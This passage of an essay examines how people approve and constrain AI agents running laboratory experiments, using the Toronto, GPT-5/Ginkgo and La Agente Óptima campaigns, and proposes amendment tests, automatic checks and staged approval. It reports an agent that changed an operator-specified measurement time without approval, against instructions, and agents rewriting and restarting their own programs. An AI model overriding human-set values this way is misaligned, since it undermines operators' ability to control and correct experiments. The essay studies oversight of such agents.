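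Two of the 480 plates had serious faults that the schema missed. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, which pushed the reactions over their 20-microliter volume. The researchers then tightened the schema. In the other, a unit conversion error produced a plate whose wells contained only glucose and ribose.

Neither the preprint's main text nor OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) names anyone who approved each round or reports whether anyone read the designs beforehand and could refuse them. According to the preprint, the system chose among valid designs using a second language model's scores in rounds 0 to 2, at random in rounds 3 and 4, and by grading GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts in round 5. People wrote the robot protocols, loaded the reagents and made the changes in the table.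 OpenAI reports that protocol improvements and reagent handling needed human oversight.

Some changes came from the laboratory's schedule. The reactions normally incubated for 20 hours, but sometimes for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Some plates instead incubated for six hours with shaking, depending on which instruments were free. GPT-5 received the actual incubation times only from round 3, so in earlier rounds it could have mistaken an effect of the incubation for an effect of the recipe.

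The published totals also differ. The preprint's results section gives 29,527 unique recipes on 480 plates, while OpenAI's page gives more than 36,000 on 580. The preprint's discussion section gives rounded versions of the larger figures. Both totals work out at about 62 recipes per plate, so the larger one probably includes about 100 plates that the smaller one leaves out, such as repeats or follow-up tests. Neither source explains the difference. The rounds in the table add up to only 28,008 recipes, 1,519 fewer than the smaller total. These discrepancies don't affect the cost per gram.

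### When the agent revises the campaign

*La Agente Óptima* raises a further difficulty because its agent writes the program that runs the campaign and can rewrite it along the way. Müller and colleagues published long extracts from the agent's conversations with its operator in the flow-reactor campaign and a detailed account of the droplet campaign, so we can see who decided what.

In the droplet campaign, the agent made no revision to the campaign without approval. The work became three campaigns in succession:

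- The first allowed up to 60% ethanol and produced 13 valid results.
- The operator then mentioned a hardware limit missing from the original instructions. The second campaign lowered the maximum to 50% and started from those 13 results.
- The third treated failed measurements as missing and started from 18 valid results.

Before each revision, the agent analyzed the problem without changing anything. The best droplet angle improved from 71.4° to 67.8°, still short of the 65° target. The operator sent 11 messages in 2 hours and 38 minutes, including the approvals, so asking first took little effort.

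#### Two changes the agent made alone

The agent had more freedom in the flow-reactor campaign. The first run failed because the fluorine setting was missing, but the instrument's error message cited a measurement time of 1.64 seconds and listed the accepted values. The operator had told the agent not to change the measurement time. Without asking for approval, the agent had its program changed to send 1.6 seconds, documented the deviation and told the operator that it would resume when the robot was ready.

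The change was only 0.04 seconds, but it would have hidden the real fault. The instrument rejected 1.64 seconds only because it was in the wrong mode. With 1.6 seconds, it would probably have accepted the request and measured hydrogen instead of fluorine. The operator noticed the missing setting, told the agent it had "overcorrected", and had it restore the original time before any run used the altered value.

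The second change was harmless. The program had paused because the optimizer took too long to suggest the next experiment. The agent wrote a version that could handle the delay, started it and reported what it had done. The new version kept the same objective and ranges and stopped at the agreed 20 experiments.

In a computational search for laser materials, a configuration error disrupted the program that evaluated candidates. The agent also fixed this error by itself, tested the fix and resumed the search. The search involved no chemicals, but a faulty fix could have changed every later score.

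#### Changes the operator requested

The flow-reactor campaign originally combined yield with a "green score" that rewarded lower use of reagents and light. After 20 valid experiments, the operator asked the agent to optimize only yield. The agent prepared a new campaign from the existing results and, as instructed, waited for permission to start it.

The next experiment reached 58.8%, up from a previous best of 48.5%. It used 51% more catalyst than the previous best and 24% more trifluoroacetic anhydride, the reagent that supplies the fluorine. Both amounts were within the original ranges, but the old objective had discouraged them. Changing the objective therefore moved the search toward stronger mixtures without changing any limits. A reviewer who had approved the ranges with the green score in mind might have expected quite different experiments.

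The operator also allowed up to three retries whenever the analysis failed a quality check, and later extended this to cover an error that had made the agent stop. Retries can greatly increase the number of runs. The operator had asked for eight more valid measurements, which could now take up to 32 runs.

Retries also affect which results count. If a mixture passes the quality check 20% of the time, allowing four attempts raises its chance of producing an accepted result to 59%. Retrying was probably reasonable here, because the failed analyses had unusually broad signals. One mixture gave an apparent yield of 25% in a failed analysis and 48.5% in a repeat that passed. But a reviewer still needs to know the retry rule to judge the final results.

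#### The technician's certification

Changes to the vial layout did have a proper approval path. RoBridge, the program that connects the agent to the robot, will not start a campaign until a technician has certified the layout. The agent submits a form requesting the chemicals and vials it needs, and the software checks it for errors. A dialog then opens on the robot's own computer, and nobody can complete it remotely. The technician logs in with a name and PIN, corrects the layout table until it matches what is in the machine, and confirms it.

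If the robot needs more vials during a campaign, it can pause while a technician certifies the corrected layout, and then resume. The log records who acted, what they did, and a digital fingerprint of the robot's state before and after. The Toronto system could have used something similar for its injection limit.

But RoBridge covers only the robot. It defines a campaign as one type of experiment with one analytical method and one certified layout. When the operator dropped the green score, the agent created a new campaign in the optimizer but kept using the existing one on the robot. A laboratory that required approval only for new robot campaigns would have missed the change of objective.

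### Rules from medicines and chemical plants

Drug manufacturers face a similar problem. *ICH Q8(R2) Pharmaceutical Development* (2009), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and companies, lets a manufacturer propose a "design space". This is the range of combinations of material properties and process settings that the manufacturer has shown to give a product of the required quality. Once a regulator has approved the design space, the manufacturer can work anywhere within it without that counting as a change. Moving outside it is a change and normally starts a new regulatory process.

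Campaign-level approval follows the same principle, but a table of ranges isn't a design space. The guideline defines a "proven acceptable range" as one that works for a single setting while the others stay constant, and it states that combining such ranges doesn't create a design space. The temperature and concentration limits in the 60-run example have this weakness.

A manufacturer demonstrates that its design space works before relying on it, whereas a laboratory runs a campaign because it doesn't yet know what works. A campaign's reviewer therefore can't show that every mixture will give a good result, and can only try to show that none would be unacceptable.

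Design spaces mainly concern where a process may operate. US process safety rules also cover what it operates with. Since 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required "management of change" at sites that hold large amounts of certain hazardous chemicals. Employers need written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, they must address:

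- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who has to authorize it

The exception is a "replacement in kind", which meets the same design specification as the item it replaces. A new bottle of the same reagent at the same grade would normally qualify, but a different DNA template or a stock solution at a new concentration would not. Changes requested by the person in charge are not exempt, which is a good reason to treat the Toronto change like any other.

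Few laboratory campaigns use enough hazardous material to fall under this rule, but its distinctions are still useful. Neither rule was written for a search whose objective can change overnight, or for a program that decides which results count, so a test for campaigns has to cover these cases too.

### A test for sorting changes

The test below combines the two rules with these additions. It is a proposal, and no study has measured how well it works. It has four outcomes:

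| Outcome | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every run stays within the limits, and any replacement meets the same specification | The campaign continues |
| Notification | Something else changes, but it cannot allow new runs, alter what an approved run does, or alter how results are measured or counted | The campaign continues, and the reviewer receives a message |
| Amendment | The change could do at least one of those things, but the objective stays the same and old results remain comparable | Affected runs wait for a person's approval |
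| New campaign | The objective changes, or old results are no longer comparable | A person approves a complete set of limits |

If nobody knows whether a change could have one of these effects, the laboratory should treat it as an amendment. The same test applies whether the agent, the operator or the head of the laboratory requests the change.

Applied to the three projects, it gives these results:

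| Change | Outcome under the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Toronto** | | |
| Raise the limit from 20 to 30 injections | Amendment | The number went straight into the record |
| **OpenAI and Ginkgo** | | |
| Reformulate stock solutions | Amendment | People made the change, no approver named |
| Add new reagents | Amendment | People bought and added them, no approver named |
| Change the DNA template and lysate | New campaign | Work continued as round 3 |
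| Give GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools | Notification | Researchers provided them |
| Tighten the schema | Notification | Researchers updated it |
| Incubate for 6 hours with shaking | Amendment | Depended on which instruments were free |
| ***La Agente Óptima*** | | |
| Lower the ethanol maximum | Notification | Operator approved it first |
| Treat failed measurements as missing | Amendment | Operator approved it first |
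| Change the measurement time to 1.6 seconds | Amendment | Agent made the change, operator reversed it |
| Restart after the optimizer's delay | Notification | Agent restarted and reported it |
| Allow retries and extend them to another error | Amendment | Operator requested both |
| Optimize yield alone | New campaign | Operator requested and approved it |

An amendment doesn't have to stop the whole campaign. In Toronto, the agent could have continued with the first 20 injections and held only the 21st while the researcher looked at a card showing the old and new limits.

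Internet access is the most debatable row. Adding it needs only notification if the schema still determines which mixtures can run. If the new tools had let GPT-5 edit the schema or control the robots directly, the change would have needed an amendment. A reviewer might also reasonably want to approve internet access for other reasons, such as protecting confidential data.

A new campaign can still use old data. The yields from the flow reactor remained valid after the objective changed, so the agent was right to reuse them. Results from before the new DNA template and lysate are harder to reuse, because the same recipe could now give a different amount of protein. They may still suggest what to try, but the optimizer shouldn't treat them as measurements of the same system.

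The approvals would not have been very frequent. Nine of the 13 rows need one, and some of those changes happened more than once, but the four in the Ginkgo project were spread over six months and 480 plates. A laboratory can reduce the number further by anticipating changes when it sets the original limits. If the limits had allowed incubation for 20 to 30 hours, changing the incubation time on a busy night would not have required an amendment, provided the software recorded the actual time and passed it to the optimizer.

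The agent shouldn't decide alone which outcome applies. In the flow-reactor campaign, the agent changed the measurement time from 1.64 seconds to 1.6 and treated this as a repair. A safer default is that any change to a human-specified value counts as an amendment until a person decides otherwise. This would have caught that change but allowed the restart after the delay.

### Several small amendments

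Even if a person approves every amendment, the campaign can drift. Suppose the 60-run campaign had started with a maximum of 1.0 mol/L instead of 2.0, still with temperatures up to 90 °C. In the earlier heat calculation, each additional 0.2 mol/L raises the highest possible temperature by 20 °C:

| Maximum concentration | Highest possible temperature |
|---|---|
| 1.0 mol/L, as first approved | 190 °C |
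| 1.2 mol/L | 210 °C |
| 1.4 mol/L | 230 °C |
| 1.6 mol/L | 250 °C |
| 1.8 mol/L | 270 °C |

The fourth amendment is no larger than the first three, but it takes the mixture past 260 °C, the temperature at which it decomposes. A reviewer who sees only "1.6 to 1.8 mol/L" has little reason to refuse after approving three similar steps. The amendment card should therefore show the original limit next to the current and proposed ones, and the reviewer should recalculate the worst case for the new limits as a whole.

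## Which automatic checks can stand between one approval and the next?

A reviewer who recalculates the worst case at every amendment will still be asleep when run 40 starts at three in the morning. Between approvals, a campaign depends on automatic checks, which accept or refuse a proposed run without asking a person. Laboratories can draw on several kinds:

| Check | Question | What the laboratory has to supply |
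|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Is the run within the written limits? | The limits |
| Simulation | Can the robot carry out the plan? | A model of the equipment and its current state |
| Safe Bayesian optimization | Will a measured safety quantity probably stay acceptable? | A way to measure it, and some runs already known to be safe |
| Chemical hazard screening | Could these substances be dangerous together? | Their identities, amounts and conditions, and reliable chemical knowledge |

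### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks a run against criteria a person wrote down, such as a range, a joint limit on several settings, a list of permitted methods or a maximum count. The Toronto software and the Ginkgo schema both worked this way. Fixed rules are fast and easy to inspect, and they always give the same result for the same run.

For the 60-run reaction that could overheat, the main check would be a single rule. The final temperature in that example is the starting temperature T plus 100 °C for every mol/L of concentration c, so requiring T + 100c ≤ 240 keeps every run at least 20 °C below the 260 °C at which the mixture decomposes. The rule excludes 17% of the area that the temperature and concentration ranges allow, of which 6 percentage points are above 260 °C and the other 11 are in the safety margin.

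But the rule works only if the figure of 100 °C per mol/L is correct. If the reaction releases 240 kJ/mol instead of 200, the mixture warms by 120 °C per mol/L. A run at 90 °C and 1.5 mol/L would then pass the check but could reach 270 °C. A rule also can't catch a hazard that nobody thought to include.

Some limits are hard to write in advance because nobody knows where they are. Chen and colleagues give examples from soft materials such as gels, where an ingredient may not dissolve or a mixture may be too thick to pipette. An agent can learn these limits from failed runs, which is reasonable when a failure only clogs a pipette but not when it could burst a vessel. The survey favors letting a language model make suggestions and using separate tools to verify them, because unchecked suggestions are prone to subtle violations of the constraints.

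### Simulation before execution

A run can meet every written limit and still be impossible for the robot to carry out. Google's VERID, which *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* introduced in October 2026, checks for this before the robot moves. It maintains a digital twin, a software copy of the robot's workspace that tracks where each plate is, how much liquid each well holds and which pipette tips are left.

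When an agent submits a program, VERID copies the digital twin's current state and runs the program on the copy. It looks for errors such as pipetting into a plate with its lid on, drawing air from an empty well or running out of tips. It repeats the check against the live state just before execution. In supervised runs an operator also had to approve the program, and the approval applied only to the exact script that had passed the simulation.

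In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span 72.0 millimeters and the trough is 71.2 millimeters long, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent switched to seven tips for mixing and took its samples in two passes of four tips each.

The simulator is much weaker at predicting how liquids behave, because it only records the transfers a program is meant to make. If a program is meant to move half the dye to the next well, the simulator records half, whatever amount really moves. In another test, an agent made a series of 11 dilutions, each meant to halve the concentration. The pipette tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where the dense dye collected, so each transfer carried forward nearly 70% of the dye. At a typical measured dilution of 1.5-fold per step, the last well would be about 24 times more concentrated than intended. In an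 assay, an error like that would badly distort the dose at which a drug candidate seems to work.

The agent noticed from the measurements that something was wrong and suspected poor mixing. A person found the full cause by watching video from the side of the plate. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimeters and changed the mixing, the dilution per step was between 1.92 and 1.99.

The seven-tip workaround also introduced an error. Mixing coated the inside of those tips with dye, which later washed into the samples and added about 41% to the intended amount. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so it looked faulty although it was the only accurate one. The agent worked this out by itself when it left the first tip dry instead and the apparent fault moved to that tip. If all eight tips had done the mixing, they would presumably have shared the same error, and none would have stood out.

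VERID can also hold rules about incompatible chemicals and maximum stirring speeds. It takes this approach from *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories. The published tests used only food coloring and water, so they don't show whether the chemical rules work. Simulation can't catch a fault that develops during a run, so some developers add monitoring. *AEGIS* (Setty, 2026) combines validation before a run with monitoring during it for open-source liquid-handling robots.

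### Safe Bayesian optimization

VERID can simulate a trough because somebody has measured it. Nobody has an equally good model of a new reaction, so safe Bayesian optimization builds a model of the danger as it goes, alongside its model of the yield. It admits a run only if

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h

Here x is the proposed settings, μ(x) is the predicted value of a safety quantity at those settings, and σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, as a standard deviation. β sets how pessimistic the check is, and h is the lowest acceptable value. The formula assumes that higher values are safer.

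In the 60-run example, the safety quantity could be the number of degrees between the highest possible final temperature and 260 °C. The laboratory would need a calorimeter to measure the heat each run releases. A thermometer in the vial would be misleading, because a small vial barely warms up. With β = 2 and h = 20 °C, the check might work like this:

| Proposed run | μ | σ | μ − 2σ | Decision |
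|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 °C, 1.0 mol/L | 90 | 10 | 70 | Admit |
| 80 °C, 1.5 mol/L, early in the campaign | 30 | 10 | 10 | Refuse |
| 80 °C, 1.5 mol/L, after several runs nearby | 30 | 3 | 24 | Admit |
| 90 °C, 2.0 mol/L | −30 | 3 | −36 | Refuse |

The second and third rows show the same mixture. The software rejects it at first because the uncertainty is too high, then allows it once nearby runs have reduced that uncertainty. According to *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, the optimizer can either look for better results inside the safe region or cautiously test conditions near its boundary to expand it.

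Before the first run, the software has no region it can classify as safe. If the model starts with a predicted margin of 50 °C and an uncertainty of 60 °C, the pessimistic prediction (the margin minus twice the uncertainty) is −70 °C everywhere, and the software blocks every run. A person therefore has to supply at least one starting point already known to be safe from the literature or earlier experiments.

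"Safe" here means "probably safe". If the errors follow a bell curve, a run that only just passes with β = 2 has a 2.3% chance of falling below the limit. Sixty such runs with independent errors would have a 75% chance of at least one violation, compared with 8% for β = 3. Most runs won't be right at the boundary, so the real risk should be lower, but a laboratory ought to choose β based on the risk across the whole campaign, not the risk of one run.

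A worse problem is that the model is built on the assumption that similar settings give similar results. If a second reaction suddenly starts at 85 °C, readings from 80 °C may give little warning. The method also can't reach the best conditions if they lie beyond a band of unsafe ones. The review also describes an alternative that lowers the score of risky runs without banning them. It recommends this when a violation is undesirable but not critical, and a firm threshold when a failed run would be expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from.

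### Chemical hazard screening

A calorimeter gives no warning of a toxic gas. Hazard screening looks at the substances themselves and what they might form together.

On the Toronto plate, for example, some wells contained ammonium persulfate and others contained sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. Hypochlorite reacts with ammonium salts to form toxic chloramines. The two oxidants were in separate wells and the amounts were tiny. But if a future agent could combine the approved oxidants freely, a rule that checked only whether each ingredient was on the list would allow the mixture.

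A person could check every pair of ingredients before a campaign. Liverpool's 25 ingredients make 300 pairs, which would be tedious but feasible to check. But they also make 2,300 groups of three, and a recipe could contain up to ten ingredients. For larger combinations, it makes more sense for software to screen each recipe when the agent proposes it.

Liu and colleagues suggest connecting their system to El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that would assess hazards before a person approves the limits. Kang, Leong and colleagues, several of whom were also involved in the Toronto study, presented the agent in June 2026. The oxidant campaign didn't include it, so how well the two would work together is unknown.

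Screening with AI models in general calls for some caution. *LABSHIELD* (March 2026), a benchmark of how well models perceive, reason and plan around laboratory hazards, found that they had "significant deficiencies in interpreting complex laboratory risks". Newer models may well do better.

Until a laboratory has measured how well its own screener performs, I think the screener should be able to block a run but not override a fixed rule. It also shouldn't be the same model that proposes the recipes, since it would probably miss the same hazards. The laboratory can test the screener fairly easily by submitting recipes known to be dangerous, without mixing anything.

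### When should the software ask a person?

Software can also hold a run until a person decides whether it should proceed. It is hard to choose triggers that catch real problems without bringing back the frequent prompts that campaign-level approval was meant to avoid.

One check holds an experiment for approval when its conditions are far from those already tested. In Liverpool, a rule that held any recipe using more of an ingredient than all earlier recipes would have caught the unexplained 3 mL of ascorbic acid. It would also have interrupted the chemists' stepwise increases in platinum, which turned out to be useful. The software should measure the change from conditions a person has reviewed. If it measures from the latest run, an agent can move far from the reviewed conditions in small steps without triggering the check.

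High uncertainty is harder to use as a trigger, because Bayesian optimization is designed to seek out uncertain runs. The trigger makes more sense for uncertainty in the safety quantity than in the yield. A language model that picks runs directly doesn't produce a σ, so the laboratory would have to fit a separate statistical model to the results to get one.

An unexpected reading is meaningful only if someone has recorded what to expect. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), the agent writes a short note before each measurement, stating the measurement's purpose, the expected signal, the likely noise and the criteria for interpreting the result. If the result doesn't match the expectation, the interpretation stays provisional and the agent may measure again. A laboratory could also refer such a mismatch to a person.

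With a threshold of two standard deviations, about 4.6% of readings will be flagged by chance if the predictions are well calibrated, or roughly three false alarms in 60 runs. A threshold of three standard deviations would reduce this to one false alarm in about six campaigns, but it would also miss larger errors. Run 23 had a predicted yield of 71 ± 6%, so only a reading below 53% or above 89% would count as unexpected, and a by-product that added ten points to the yield would go unnoticed.

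Controls can catch some of these errors. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on Google's laboratory, describes a search for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a muscle protein. The system initially identified one molecule as better, but an added control showed that the molecule didn't recognize the target. Google calls the system a research prototype, and people still review the designs and supervise the robot.

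The "AI advisor" at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago instead alerts researchers when a self-driving laboratory's performance declines, as Dailing describes in *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control*. The researchers can then switch the search strategy or refine the search space. The team used the advisor to develop a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons, and reported a 150% improvement over material made with the previous leading technique. That figure covers the whole approach, so it doesn't show how much the alerts contributed.

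The advisor's trigger is designed for efficiency, so it would miss a campaign heading toward a dangerous mixture with an excellent yield, because performance would not decline. Researchers also don't have to respond, which makes the advisor a form of monitoring. To work as a safety trigger, it would have to hold the next run until somebody answered.

### A failed control in a quantum laboratory

A shift in reference measurements can also be a trigger. The most detailed recent example comes from physics. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents studied quantum spins, tiny magnetic moments in a diamond that microwave pulses can control. The agents derived a rule to predict how the spins respond to untested pulse sequences, then tested it. People built the apparatus and set limits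 such as maximum voltage and power.

Before taking data, the agent acting as principal investigator set the accuracy criteria and the controls, and specified that any run with a failed control would count as inconclusive. The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria, but two controls failed, so the agent classified the run as inconclusive.

A second agent traced the failure to drift. The signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning, then jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the room lights. The experiment alternated between two programs every ten minutes, so measurements that should have matched were taken at different times, and the signal had changed in between.

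The agents shortened the alternation to 30 seconds, but a control still failed in a short trial. They then moved the comparison into a single program, and the next trial passed. The final six-hour run met the original criteria and passed every control. The agents also added a trigger that flagged any sudden jump larger than both 1% and six standard errors.

This outcome is encouraging, because the agents could easily have accepted a result that agreed with their own theory. But it is only one episode, and the decision went from one AI agent to another, so it doesn't show whether a trigger would bring in a person at the right moment. By the test in the previous section, changing how the experiment takes measurements would be an amendment and need a person's approval.

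An automatic check can also fail when a value is undefined. In the same study, a number overflowed in one of the reference diagnostics, which left the standard error undefined. The agent noticed, fixed the calculation and reanalyzed the same data against the unchanged cutoff. In most programming languages, checking whether an undefined number exceeds a threshold returns "false", so a carelessly written alarm would not go off. Triggers should hold the run when a value is missing or undefined.

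In *Agent-assisted experimental strategy transfer across quantum processors* (2026), the reference checks on one processor kept alternating between pass and fail, so the agent required two passes in a row. An operator then readjusted the instrument before the work continued. Requiring two passes is sensible because a faulty instrument that passes half the time would pass twice in a row only a quarter of the time, if the checks are independent.

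Drift can be so common that stopping the campaign every time it appears is impractical. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes a campaign of 151 experiments that ran unattended for 20.8 hours. Drift limited the precision of 25 of the 34 experiments that the agent scored. An alarm set to go off at any detectable drift would have interrupted someone repeatedly. It would be better to let the software correct for small, steady drift and alert someone only to sudden or large changes.

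### Staged approval for the 60-run example

A laboratory can combine these checks with a policy of widening the scope of its approvals as evidence comes in. *El Agente en acción* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in computational research. AI agents searched for longer-lived molecular quantum bits, and the principal investigator approved extensions to the campaign and the criteria for screening candidates.

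The scheme below is an untested illustration that uses the invented heat values from the overheating example. The other four settings keep their original ranges throughout.

| Stage | Runs | Temperature | Concentration | Highest final temperature | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer limits | None yet | 40–90 °C | 0.5–2.0 mol/L, with T + 100c ≤ 240 | 240 °C | 1 |
| Single review | 1–6 | 40–60 °C | 0.5–1.0 mol/L | 160 °C | 6 |
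| Small region | 7–24 | 40–60 °C | 0.5–1.0 mol/L | 160 °C | 1 |
| Wider region | 25–32 | 40–75 °C | 0.5–1.4 mol/L | 215 °C | 1 |
| Full region | 33–60 | 40–90 °C | 0.5–2.0 mol/L, with T + 100c ≤ 240 | 240 °C | 1 |

That makes ten approvals. If triggers return another three runs to the reviewer, the total is 13, still far fewer than 60.

The stages also fit around working hours. With one vessel and one-hour runs, the reviewer approves the outer limits and the first run at 9 a.m., then the next five runs over the following hours. At 3 p.m. they approve the small region, and its 18 runs last until 9 the next morning. They open the wider region at that point and the full region at 5 p.m. If the reviewer always answers promptly and no trigger fires, the campaign finishes on the third evening, after 2.5 days, the same as with a single approval.

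In return, the reviewer sees measured heat before the agent reaches the hotter mixtures. If the reaction really releases 240 kJ/mol, the first six runs could reach at most 180 °C, well below the danger point, and the calorimeter would reveal the error. The reviewer could then lower the maximum concentration in the wider region from 1.4 to 1.3 mol/L and change the joint rule to T + 120c ≤ 240. With a single approval based on the wrong value, the agent could have gone to 90 °C and 1.5 mol/L on its first run.

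These checks can slow the search. Run 23 from the original example, at 78 °C and 1.6 mol/L, would have to wait until at least run 33. If the best yield is in that area, the agent has 28 runs left to find it instead of 60, though the earlier results still help its model. A trigger that fires just after 5 p.m. could also leave the vessel idle for 16 hours. After a trigger such as a large jump, the software could return to the last region the reviewer approved and keep working there overnight. If the reference samples have shifted, it should wait, because every new result would be in doubt.

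## Which experiments call for approval of every run?

The staged scheme suits a reaction whose main danger is overheating, because a calorimeter can detect overheating while it is still slight. Some experiments are too harmless to need ten approvals, and others have hazards that no instrument would reveal in time. Several groups have published views on when a person should have to approve an experiment, but none tested one arrangement against another, so what follows is mostly argument.

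### What researchers have proposed

In *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, Tobias and Wahab ask that "the responsible humans review and approve all experimental plans and executable code". They also want laboratories to separate their systems strictly enough that nothing can alter the plans or code after approval. The reviewer should consider the hazards of the materials, the sequences of any biological molecules, how the materials are mixed and disposed of, and what happens after a spill.

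One reason they give is that no legal system holds a machine liable for damage, so people who are harmed may struggle to get redress if no person approved the experiment. They also think that AI is not yet trustworthy enough to be in charge of safety, and that one prominent accident could set back the whole field.

They don't directly address whether a plan with ranges would satisfy them, but it probably would. They describe people who specify the variables, constraints and objective, then let the laboratory work for weeks, which would be impossible if every run needed its own approved plan. The legal argument also applies to ranges, since whoever signs them can answer for every run inside them.

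The requirement to approve all code is harder to meet. A Bayesian optimizer can use one program for a whole campaign and change only the numbers, so a person can approve the program once. AILA, the microscope agent, wrote a new program for each step, each of which a person would have to approve. A laboratory that wants a single approval therefore has to give its agent a fixed program with blanks for the settings. The agent can't rewrite the program partway through the campaign, as *La Agente Óptima* did, unless somebody approves the new version.

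Liu and colleagues argue for giving an agent autonomy by defining where it may act. They want to reserve experts for exceptional decisions, because many decisions between experiments need expertise but recur constantly. Their argument depends on limits that software can enforce. The Toronto campaign had such limits for its measurements.

In *Agentic Laboratories of the Future* (2026), Le Cong of Stanford University and colleagues sort decisions by how much judgment they need. Agents would handle predictable work, such as routing results and checking protocol constraints, while ambiguous, surprising or high-consequence steps would go to a person. Cong gave a simpler rule to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Cong co-founded LabOS, a system that assists scientists at the bench, and so has a stake in keeping them there.

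The protocol determines how strict this rule is. The agent can choose 78 °C without asking if the protocol says "40 to 90 °C", but needs approval if it says "70 °C". Cong also suggests putting the rule in the agent's instructions, which is weaker than enforcing it with separate software because agents sometimes depart from their instructions.

Escalation is also weak because, as Cong and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can't reliably report a problem it hasn't recognized. In Liverpool, the model returned to an outdated recipe in batch 29 and kept building on it. A rule telling it to report surprises would not have helped, because it hadn't detected anything unexpected.

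Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, prioritize safeguards over autonomy. They would confine autonomous work to well-characterized, lower-risk settings whose limits have passed practical tests and expert review, then widen its scope as the agent meets safety targets. One reason is that a series of steps can be harmful even if each looks harmless, so a filter on single requests may miss the danger.

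Tang and colleagues' strictest suggestion is that a committee of experts approve each query to a critical tool that could raise safety concerns. If the committee took a day to answer each query and every run in the 60-run example needed one, the campaign would take at least 60 days instead of 2.5. They accept that more thorough checks slow the work and offer the committee only as one possible solution.

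### What a biosafety committee approves

Biologists in the United States already need approval for many experiments. The Guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA at institutions the NIH funds. A biosafety committee at each institution reviews projects rather than individual runs.

The level of review depends on the type of experiment. Emory University's *EHS-423, Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Experiments Covered by NIH Guidelines* lists options that include approval before the work begins and only notice when it begins. Some experiments, such as certain transfers of drug resistance to microorganisms, need approval from both NIH and the committee, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

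An approved project returns to the committee when it changes in ways that matter for safety. An NIH brochure gives the examples of a new source of DNA and a new combination of a host organism with the carrier that delivers DNA into it.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines and cover biohazards more broadly. Committees could approve a project for up to three years. Researchers would need approval before making any change that could affect the original biosafety assessment. Like the test for amendments proposed earlier, this rule depends on what a change could do rather than how large it is. The policy would apply from six months after NIH publishes a final version, which means spring 2027 at the earliest, since NIH took comments until 19 October 2026.

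The draft would also make some approvals easier. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), one committee member or a small group could approve certain classes of work, including research with well-characterized cell lines, on behalf of the whole committee. The current Guidelines don't allow this.

Biosafety rules therefore respond to greater risk by requiring more senior approval and stronger containment, not by having the committee approve every run. This is a useful precedent for campaign-level approval, but the committee normally approves projects in which trained people plan the individual experiments. A scientist at the bench can decide that an experiment looks wrong, and an agent that chooses and starts the runs removes that informal check.

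### Five features that affect the choice

Five features of an experiment help determine how often a person should approve: the severity of the worst outcome, whether anyone can reverse it, how new the materials are, what a run costs, and whether somebody can write the hazard as a rule. The published positions give them different weight:

| Feature | Tobias and Wahab | Liu and colleagues | Cong and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
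|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Approve every plan, whatever its severity | Add a hazard assessment before approving the limits | Approve high-consequence steps | Possibly have experts approve each use of critical tools |
| Reversibility | Plan for containment and safe shutdown | Not a stated criterion | Not a separate criterion | Have agents simulate long-term consequences first |
| Novelty | Review the materials in the plan | Admit only registered samples | Approve anything outside the protocol | Allow autonomy only in well-characterized work |
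| Cost of a run | Not a stated criterion | Cap the number of injections | Have the agent weigh cost when choosing runs | Not a stated criterion |
| Hazard as a rule | Use safety data, but keep human approval | Have software enforce the limits | Have agents check protocol constraints | Restrict the available actions |

Severity gets the most attention. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* similarly recommends adjusting the thresholds for control of physical experiments to the severity of the risk. But severity alone can't justify approving every run, because the reviewer also has to be able to see the problem. A simple calculation shows why. Reviewing a run is worthwhile if

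p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the run is faulty, q is the chance that the reviewer catches the fault, L is the loss this prevents, and c is the cost of the review, including any waiting.

Suppose a review costs $20, one run in 100 is faulty, and the reviewer catches 60% of faults. Reviewing every run pays off only if a faulty run would waste more than about $3,300. For an accident that would cost $10 million, review pays off even if only one run in 100,000 would cause it, because the expected saving is $60 per run. But if the hazard doesn't show in the proposal, the reviewer can't catch it, and the review achieves nothing however bad the accident would be. The money would be better spent on a sensor or a containment cabinet.

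The formula also treats harm as a loss that can be averaged over many runs. This is reasonable for wasted reagents and ruined plates, because a laboratory can absorb many of them, but not for injuries or explosions. For severe and irreversible outcomes, the laboratory should first ask whether the run is acceptable at all.

Every number in the calculation is less reliable when the materials are novel. The laboratory has some idea of p and L for a familiar reaction, but for an unfamiliar one, a reviewer may be guessing as much as the agent. The reviewer may then learn more from a small test under containment than from rereading the proposal.

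Rules work best when the hazard depends on a quantity that a machine can measure and limit. In the diamond experiment described by Mansouri and colleagues, people configured and checked a separate safety agent with preset limits on voltage and power. Nobody needs to approve each pulse if the software reliably blocks any that exceed the limits. It is much harder to write a rule that determines whether a new protein is harmless.

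### Three cases

The table applies the five features to three hypothetical experiments. The last row is a judgment, since nobody has tested these arrangements against each other.

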